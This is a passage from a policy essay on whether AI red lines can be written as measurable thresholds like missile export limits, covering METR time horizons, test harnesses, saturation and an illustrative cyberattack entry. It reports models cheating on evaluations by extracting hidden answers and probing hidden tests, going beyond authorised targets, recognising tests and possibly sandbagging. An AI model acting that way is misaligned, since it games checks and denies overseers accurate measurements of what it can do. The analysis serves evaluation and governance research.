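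Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a chosen subject, can also raise a score later. It requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so it is easiest with open models. It usually costs far less than the original training, so a user with modest resources can produce a model that its developer never tested.

Engineers can calculate the trajectory that takes a missile furthest because the physics is known, but testers have to search for the best harness for a model. They may not find it, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Missile buyers can also improve what they bought, for instance by fitting larger tanks, but each buyer has to rebuild the hardware. Once someone has written a better harness, anyone can copy it because it is software.

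Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on a proprietary harness that rival developers cannot use. The objection is fair for a ranking, but it has less force for a red line on capability, which concerns the most a system can do. Applying the MTCR's approach would therefore mean using the 99.9 percent score.

### Operational restrictions and safeguards

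Some safeguards are separate from the model. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests is a second program that a developer can switch off for a test. Switching it off corresponds well to ignoring a missile's operating rules.

The comparison fails for safeguards that come from training. When a model is trained to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, the refusal is part of its weights, and removing it takes further training. This produces a slightly different model, which may also be better or worse at other things. If testers leave the refusals in place, they may record a low score for a model that could answer correctly.

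Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. Foreign analysts can estimate a missile's range by watching a test flight, but they can't watch a closed model work without its safeguards unless the developer lets them. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, METR (2026) received both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review, but warns that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

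Published results do not always make clear the conditions under which a model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two models in a test of whether they exceed their instructions. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", while Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The sentence making this comparison gives the state of the safeguards only for Sol. If Astra's safeguards were on, the comparison reveals little about how the models themselves differ.

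### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to give the ability of AI agents a unit. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long skilled people need to do them. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually several times less.

The calculation described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with how long each task takes people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. METR uses estimates for tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions.

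The model then attempts the same tasks. METR first tries out harnesses on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the task's length in human time, and β is the steepness of the curve. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50 percent time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The 80 percent horizon is shorter:

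h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

For a hypothetical model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these results:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91 percent |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80 percent |
| 4 hours | 66 percent |
| 12 hours | 50 percent |
| 30 hours | 37 percent |

These values are close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80 percent. The model would therefore have crossed an 8-hour red line if the line used the 50 percent rate, but stayed well below it if the line used the 80 percent rate. Missile assessors don't have to choose a success rate, because a rocket that fails on half of its flights still has the same range.

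The right success rate depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily retry a failed break-in needs only occasional success, so even 50 percent may be too strict a test of danger. An agent that works for days without supervision needs to be far more reliable. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A horizon is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a modest horizon could still be completely reliable at a particular dangerous task.

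### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

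| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle row's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

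Counting a run as a success when the model stole the answer exaggerates its ability at the work METR wants to measure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. Counting the run as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding such runs avoids both errors but removes most of the evidence about long tasks. For a red line on hacking, the theft itself would be relevant evidence. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two laboratories could get different cheating rates from the same model.

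METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but another organisation could not have derived it from the time horizon.

### The tasks and the curve

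Even without cheating, a time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. This raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of the older GPT-4 by 57 percent. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. That made less difference, although two of the five models METR compared did significantly better under the old software.

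The new collection had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost every task in it. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

As models approached the longest tasks, their scores depended more on the statistical method. On 3 March METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curve, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Later that month, METR (2026) published a detailed examination of its method, with Opus 4.6 as the main example, and found that several equally reasonable curves gave 50 percent horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

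In one experiment in that examination, the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. A developer who wanted a higher horizon could therefore benefit from a few careless mistakes by its model. An export limit on missiles would not work if making a missile worse could increase its measured range.

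Human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how this uncertainty affects time horizons. Horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the calculation accounted for people who had tried a task and failed. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

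The doubling time of horizons was much more robust. It changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. This is reassuring for forecasters but less so for regulators, since a threshold applies to a model's horizon rather than to how fast horizons grow.

However, rapid growth limits the practical effect of an error. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 means that models cross a threshold about five months earlier or later. The gap between METR's lowest and highest values for Sol corresponds to about a year and a half.

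METR has since added longer tasks. In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models such as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

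The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, where a program cannot check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but their scores depend on who grades them, so they are harder to turn into a limit that rival governments would accept.

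### A test that the model can recognise

A missile's range doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it, but a language model's test results may, because the text of a test may contain signs that it is a test, such as an artificial company name or a suspiciously neat problem. Researchers call a model's ability to detect these signs "evaluation awareness." METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 also often produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested.

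A model that recognises a test of its tendencies may follow the rules there and break them elsewhere, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR may become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a test before release can settle the matter, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

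A capability test can also produce too low a score if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. A model might do this if a high score would lead to restrictions. A missile seller has the same incentive to understate a missile's range, but an engineer can check that claim against the design, while nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights.

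Testers have partial remedies. They can make the test resemble ordinary use, or fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which may bring out abilities that ordinary instructions do not. They can also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This works best if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and METR praises OpenAI for not doing so.

Sandbagging and poor elicitation both make scores too low, so a model may have an ability despite a low score. A high score achieved without cheating proves that the model has the ability. Tests are therefore better suited to showing that a model has crossed a red line than to showing that it has not.

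### Saturation and leaked test items

A test also stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Such scores cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. Missile range has no maximum score, so the rules for measuring a range of 300 km work equally well for an intercontinental missile.

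ARC Prize said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a model had general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the world. The foundation also expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, so the test became outdated sooner than its designers thought likely.

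Scores can also rise because a model has seen the questions. Test questions on the internet may end up in training data, by accident or otherwise, and the model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private for this reason. When it recalculated its 50 percent horizons in March using only the private tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

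METR doubts that leaked answers explain this difference, although it looks like a sign of them. Anthropic denied training on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of tasks that involved optimising AI software, which Opus 4.6 was generally good at. If METR is right, a few unusual tasks out of more than 200 changed the result by hours.

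Keeping a test's questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it makes the test harder to use between governments. If a country's model failed a secret test, that country would have to trust whoever held the questions. By contrast, the MTCR's definitions of range and payload are public, so any government can repeat a disputed calculation.

### From test tasks to real work

Regulators care about what a model can do outside the test. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained and clearly specified, and it acknowledges that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. It has also found that agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks for a correct answer.

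Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. The October figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35 percent. Applying METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a week on METR's new tasks.

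In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He also finds that the gap between benchmarks and practice widened between June and October. He makes a strong case against treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of real research. But part of the gap comes from the people rather than the models, because METR's contractors are new to each task while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. A task that takes an insider two hours might take a newcomer much longer.

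A model's score depends at least as much on the type of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. A single number for "AI research" would not show this difference, and people setting a red line need to know which of these activities is dangerous.

A score understates a model's capability when the harness is weak and overstates it when the tasks are tidy. A missile's calculated range can also be wrong, but it at least estimates the distance the missile would fly in war.

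### What a standard procedure could settle

Supporters of numerical red lines can answer much of this by pointing to the MTCR, which controlled missiles for 15 years before its members defined range. AI testers could likewise agree on a harness, a computing budget, a success rate, the state of the safeguards and how to treat cheating. Two laboratories that followed the same procedure should then get similar scores. ARC Prize's labelled results and METR's published calculations are early steps towards this.

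The number does not have to be very accurate either. Governments kept using MTOPS for more than eight years after learning that it could be wrong by a factor of two. METR's confidence intervals are often about that wide.

Most missiles, however, had ranges far from 300 km, so the missing definition mattered only for a few. AI regulators would lack this advantage, because AI models improve so quickly that every leading developer will pass through any threshold. If horizons double every four months and a measurement may be wrong by a factor of two either way, a developer's models would be in dispute for about eight months, while their horizons grew from half the threshold to twice it. A large company may release several models in that time.

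An agreed procedure would make scores comparable but still incomplete. MTCR members only had to choose the conditions for measuring range, which existed before they defined it. A time horizon exists only in relation to a set of tasks, so replacing the tasks changes the quantity being measured. Even with an agreed procedure, a better harness could soon improve the model's performance, and regulators could not tell from the score whether the model had recognised the test.

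Regulators could allow for these errors by setting the limit well below the level they fear and by repeating the tests when better harnesses appear. A limit that low would also restrict models that turn out to be harmless, much as the MTCR's rules restrict weather rockets. A model released with open weights would remain a problem, because a later test might show that it was already over the limit when it was released, and nobody could recall the copies.

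## Which AI red lines can be written as parameters

Even with an agreed test procedure, governments would have to choose something worth limiting. They measured computers with standard formulas but had to keep raising the limits, which eventually affected almost no computer sellers. The missile limits on range and payload set in 1987 are still in force, largely because those were good things to measure.

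### Five conditions

The record of export controls suggests that a parameter works under five conditions:

1. The harm needs a minimum of some quantity. A country's first nuclear bomb is likely to weigh around 500 kg, so a missile that cannot carry that much cannot deliver it.
2. The quantity belongs to the item. A missile's range follows from its design, whoever owns it.
3. Officials can establish the quantity before the item spreads. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from drawings.
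4. Crossing the line later is costly or visible. A buyer who wants more range has to rebuild the missile and then fly it, where other countries can watch.
5. Few legitimate items lie above the line. Otherwise officials spend their time on harmless trade and come under pressure to raise the limit.

| Condition | Missiles | Computers | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needs a minimum quantity | Yes for nuclear warheads, no for chemical and biological ones | No, the first bomb designers used slide rules | For some harms, such as a complete cyberattack |
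| The quantity belongs to the item | Yes | Partly, because buyers can link computers | Partly, because scores depend on harness, tools and budget |
| Officials can establish it before the item spreads | Yes, from the design | Yes, from the specifications | Only by testing a trained model, and a low score proves little |
| Crossing the line later is costly or visible | Usually | No | No if the weights are public, partly if the developer hosts the model |
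| Few legitimate items lie above the line | Yes, apart from space launchers and large drones | Not for more than a few years | Not for more than a few months |

Missiles built for nuclear warheads nearly meet all five conditions. Computers clearly met one, because a manufacturer could always calculate the official score before a sale, but they did not clearly meet the other four.

AI models are easier to control after release than missiles if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The developer can retest a model when a better harness appears, and it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. An exporter cannot switch off a missile it has already delivered. A developer that publishes the weights loses both options.

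Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. They measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, and experts from either side could check the reading. The paper finds no comparable method for detecting in advance what harm an AI system might do.

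The timing of the measurement matters as much as its accuracy. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a Canadian professor who advises his university on AI considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, they have "information, not a warning". Because training computation is visible during the run, he favours monitoring it, but only as a warning indicator.

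### An illustrative entry for cyberattacks

Cyberattack is the most promising subject for a numerical red line, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, The Last Ones, already tests models on such a sequence of steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to steal data from a protected database in 32 steps, which are grouped into 9 milestones. The model works in a standard harness with common hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

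The entry below is an illustration, written for this comparison in the style of the MTCR's Annex. No government or developer has proposed it.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Item | AI models capable of completing an attack on the reference network without human help |
| Reference network | The Last Ones, or a secret variant that the participating governments accept as equally difficult |
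| Upper category | The model completes all 32 steps in 50 percent or more of runs. Governments normally refuse release |
| Lower category | The model completes all 32 steps at least once, or averages 16 steps or more. Governments judge release case by case |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per run |
| Harness | Whichever harness on an agreed public list gives the highest score |
| Safeguards | Filters off and trained refusals removed |
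| Number of runs | 150 |
| Review | The entry lapses after 12 months unless the governments renew it |

The lower category uses the average number of steps completed because full completions give little warning. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished, but other models were finishing two months later.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for all developers that is close to this entry. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones network even once, with a fixed harness and 100 million tokens. The paper argues that a limit of zero completions is easier to defend than any other number, because no model released before 2026 had completed the network. It also proposes separate, higher limits for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

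Advocates' best argument for a shared limit is what happened in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network test in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Under a shared limit, both companies would have had the same obligation.

### How many runs it takes

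A result from ten runs is compatible with a wide range of true success rates, shown below as a 95 percent confidence interval. The intervals use the exact binomial method, which Anterola and colleagues also recommend. The last column assumes that the tests met the entry's other conditions.

| Model | Average steps | Complete runs | 95 percent interval | Result under the illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
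| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22 percent | Neither category |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31 percent | Lower category |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56 percent | At least the lower category |
| Mythos Preview, April result | Not listed | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent | At least the lower category |
| Mythos Preview, May result | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent | At least the lower category |

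The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap so much that chance alone could explain the apparent doubling between April and May. Neither result establishes whether the model was above or below 50 percent.

Suppose the limit is a 50 percent success rate, and a regulator accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly restricting a model that is exactly at the limit. With ten runs, the regulator needs at least nine successes to show that the model's true rate is above the limit. A developer who had to show with the same confidence that the rate is below the limit could have at most one success. Two to eight successes would prove neither claim, so whether the model is restricted would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

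More runs narrow the gap. To distinguish a model with a true success rate of 60 percent from one at the 50 percent limit, the number of runs is about

n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 152

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of restricting a model at the limit, and the 0.842 to a 20 percent risk of missing a model whose true rate is 60 percent. At 100 million tokens a run, 150 runs use 15 billion tokens. For a model whose true rate is 55 percent, the same formula gives about 620 runs.

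When a limit is near zero, it is easier to prove that a model can do the task than that it cannot, because a single success proves that it can. A model that completes the network in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing all of its first ten. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 5 percent.

Anterola and colleagues wanted to keep their limit from depending on a single lucky run, so they apply it only when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. This condition makes no difference, because with the exact method the lower end is above zero after any success. One success in ten, for example, gives an interval of 0.3 to 45 percent. To require more than one success, they would have to require a lower end above some positive figure, such as 5 percent, and defend that figure.

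Governments can use statistics to calculate how many runs a given level of confidence requires, but they have to choose that level themselves. Daley recalls the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismological results. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

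The 150 runs also reduce only random error. They measure precisely how well a model attacks one network, but don't show how typical that network is.

### A fine-tune, a saturated test and a defender

Suppose a model completes the network in 40 percent of runs, and a user then fine-tunes it on records of successful attacks. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, the original model's success rate on each step was about 97.2 percent. Raising that rate to 98.4 percent would bring the completion rate to 60 percent. The fine-tuned model would then exceed the limit, even though the original was tested correctly and did not.

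The entry could allow for this by having testers fine-tune the model first, using up to a stated share of the computation that went into training it. Someone would still have to choose the share. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) suggests counting a capability if users can reach it with "low-resource modifications". By that test, a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to recognise military targets is not a weapon. The American agreement with China on missiles also ran into the problem of how much modification to assume. The problem is worse for AI because modifying a model is much cheaper than modifying a missile.

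If the test saturates, with every new model completing the network every time, it can no longer rank the models, but all of them are clearly over 50 percent. If governments find at the review that the whole industry is above the line, they will have to either refuse every new model or adopt a harder network, and a 50 percent success rate on the new network has no fixed relation to 50 percent on the old one. They could run the same few models on both networks to find a rough conversion, as long as developers keep those models available.

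The entry does not separate attackers from defenders, the same problem governments had with intrusion software. Anterola and colleagues cite a project in which AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That list could help attackers or defenders, depending on who gets it first.

The researchers' estimate of the harm from AI-assisted attacks leaves out defence, as they acknowledge. For a model like Mythos Preview with public access, they estimate $67.9 billion a year. To bring the harm below $1 billion, they calculate that vetting users and monitoring their requests would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access. These figures rest largely on the researchers' own assumptions, so they give auditors a rough target at most. But the calculation shows that a licence for defenders would depend on how well the developer checks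 its customers, which is not a property of the model.

### Sorting the common red lines

The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law, met in London in December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries looked for "measurable and enforceable" thresholds for red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the ideas that gained notable support, though the participants did not agree on all of them. Most are prohibitions stated in words. The participants wanted a threshold for slowing down or stopping development, but the report describes it as "yet to be defined".

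The reason becomes clearer when the red lines are sorted by what they restrict:

| Red line | What it restricts | Possible parameter | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Capability | Share of runs that complete an attack on a reference network | Defenders need the same ability |
| Weapons assistance | Capability | Chance of success with AI, divided by the chance without it | No test covers the whole process |
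| Research automation | Capability | Pace of AI progress, compared with a fixed trend | The pace belongs to a company, not a model |
| Replication | Capability and tendency | Success rate at the hardest necessary task | Models may find a way around that task |
| Manipulation | Capability and use | Average change in people's beliefs | The harm depends on the audience and its size |
| Deception | Tendency | Rate in test scenarios | The rate may not hold outside the test |
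| Resistance to shutdown | Tendency | Rate in test scenarios | The rate may not hold outside the test |
| Control of nuclear weapons | Use | None needed | Inspectors must establish that a human really decides |

Help with weapons can be measured by degree, but Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a limit for biological weapons. They divide the process into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each to get the overall chance. Models already help considerably with planning, but the hardest stages involve practical skill and physical materials. If a group has an 80 percent chance of completing the planning stage and a model raises this to 100 percent, the group's overall chance of success rises by only a quarter. A limit based on knowledge tests would therefore restrict models for help that changes the outcome very little.

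They would instead set the limit at a given increase in the overall chance, perhaps a doubling, and only if the help comes at the hardest stages. No existing test measures this, and researchers cannot compare their estimates with real events because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Anthropic's own trials come closest to such a test. Scores for written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's signal level of 2. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and fall may both be noise.

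Research automation has the most developed formula. Anterola and colleagues compare successive models from one company on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The rate of progress is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an earlier and a later model and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. A company crosses the limit if r is at least five times the old trend over at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 161 and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. This is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with a trend of 16.4, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and below the limit.

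Proponents of the fivefold limit chose it because OpenAI's policy uses it, and they argue that it matches Anthropic's twofold threshold. Five times the normal pace for three months brings 12 extra months of progress, and so does twice the normal pace for a year. But the two rules agree only over those periods. A company that kept up 2.7 times the normal pace for a year would gain about 20 extra months and never reach the fivefold limit. A common minimum that every company can accept is likely to be the least cautious company's rule.

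The Athens participants raised a more basic objection to limits on self-improvement. AI already helps build AI, and its share of the work grows continuously, so any particular limit looks arbitrary. The 300 km missile limit looks arbitrary too, since a missile that flies 299 km is hardly safer, but it was useful because it roughly matched the distances at which a new nuclear power might attack. Nobody has identified a comparable threshold for research automation, which would be the pace at which oversight stops working.

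Manipulation can also be measured, for example by comparing people's beliefs before and after they talk to a model. The Athens participants suggested comparing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. They could not agree on how much influence counts as "material", and effects vary from person to person and may appear much later. Several warned that the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence could mean nobody ever acts on some harms. This is a good reason not to require a numerical threshold for every red line. A ban on public systems that can produce child sexual abuse material, which the participants also discussed, needs no threshold because no amount is acceptable.

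Deception and resistance to shutdown are tendencies. Testers can measure how often a model deceives people in a set of scenarios, which is useful for comparing models. But this rate makes a poor limit because a developer can train a model to behave well in scenarios like those in the test without changing its behavior elsewhere. A capability score is harder to reduce in this way, since a model that really cannot attack a test network is unlikely to be able to attack a similar real one.

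To address these tendencies, the Athens participants proposed restrictions that an inspector could check directly. One would deny advanced models control of the hardware they run on and access to large financial or cloud services. Another would ban systems that update their own weights in real time without human involvement. Much like the 2020 American entry for satellite-image software, the ban on self-updating describes a design feature, so an engineer could apply it without running a test. The participants recognised that a capable model might get around restrictions on access by exploiting a flaw or persuading a person to help.

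A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons is a rule of use, and it can be absolute because a government either gives an AI system authority to launch or does not, however capable the system is. Compliance is hard to verify, because an officer who approves every recommendation without thinking still formally satisfies the rule. Rules of use also have far more support in existing law than limits on capabilities. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues reviewed, all 19 provisions aimed at capabilities came from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, so negotiators would find little national practice to build on for the most dangerous capabilities.

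### Whether a concrete line drifts from the danger

Some researchers doubt that a precise red line can closely match the danger it is meant to prevent. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. The participants were divided on red lines for automated research, though almost all favoured more transparency. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement.

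Anterola and colleagues attribute $67.9 billion in yearly cyber harm to a model like Mythos Preview, but only about a quarter of it comes from the kind of intrusion that The Last Ones measures. Most of the rest comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware. They estimate that a model that failed every run of that test would still add $49.9 billion in harm. They argue that their limit does not depend on the dollar estimate, because the first complete attack marks a real change in what models can do. That is a reasonable basis for a limit on sophisticated attacks, but a model could stay within that limit and still do enormous damage through fraud.

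The researchers also worried that a red line drawn too early could block useful work and that one drawn too late would do nothing. One participant expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that also fits the 300 km limit. The sample is small and self-selected from the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, but participants who supported red lines saw these problems too.

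In January 2026 Gupta and Reddie proposed thresholds tied more closely to the danger. They argue that American policy treated training computation as the threat itself. Ukraine's army runs targeting models on modest hardware. These models have only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, so no computation limit aimed at the largest models would cover them.

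Gupta and Reddie propose that an independent public body continuously test what different combinations of data, algorithms and hardware can do. Each test would specify the data, scoring, operating conditions and hardware. A cyber test, for example, would record how long a system takes to find a flaw and how often its attack works. The results would determine the export thresholds. If testers found that a dangerous task had become possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its limits immediately.

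Basing thresholds on benchmarks would tie them more closely to actual danger, but might make them unworkable. If a benchmark showed that a harm needs very little computing power, the limit would have to fall to a level that covers ordinary chips with millions of legitimate buyers. The US government had the same difficulty with computers in 2000 and raised the limit. Better evidence of where the danger begins does not make a widely available item easier to control. Gupta and Reddie themselves warn that developers may learn to do well on the benchmarks and that a central testing body could favour companies with easy access to it.

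### A catch-all test beside the number

A catch-all test based on intended use, like the one the MTCR's members added in 1993, would cover some cases that a numerical threshold misses. An AI version might require a licence for any model, whatever its score, if the developer knows, or a government has told it, that a user intends to build weapons of mass destruction or attack essential services.

Such a test would cover small models like those used in Ukraine if they were destined for a prohibited use, even though no capability limit for general models would reach them. It would also help when a model's score is too close to the limit to be conclusive, and it would let a security company use a model that a criminal group could not. Similarly, under Gupta and Reddie's definition of AI weaponization, a system qualifies if someone intends to cause harm with it or if it can already cause harm.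 *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends combining capability tests with analysis of attackers and likely damage, because no method for setting a threshold is perfect.

AI developers are in a better position to apply a catch-all than exporters of pumps and gyroscopes, who rarely see an item again after delivery. A company that hosts its model receives every request and can notice when a customer's requests don't match their stated purpose. A legal duty to look for such mismatches would mean more surveillance of users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

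The case for also keeping a numerical threshold is that a government that wants a sale can skew its judgement of the buyer, but would find it much harder to explain away a score of 140 completed attacks in 150 runs. The threshold can also be applied without knowing anything about the user. This matters most for open weights, because a developer that publishes a model cannot know who will download it and so cannot assess their intentions.

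Neither the catch-all nor the numerical threshold covers an AI system that causes harm on its own initiative. The catch-all depends on a person's bad intentions, and the threshold measures what the system can do when someone directs it. To address deception and resistance to shutdown, regulators would have to restrict what the system can access and monitor it in use.
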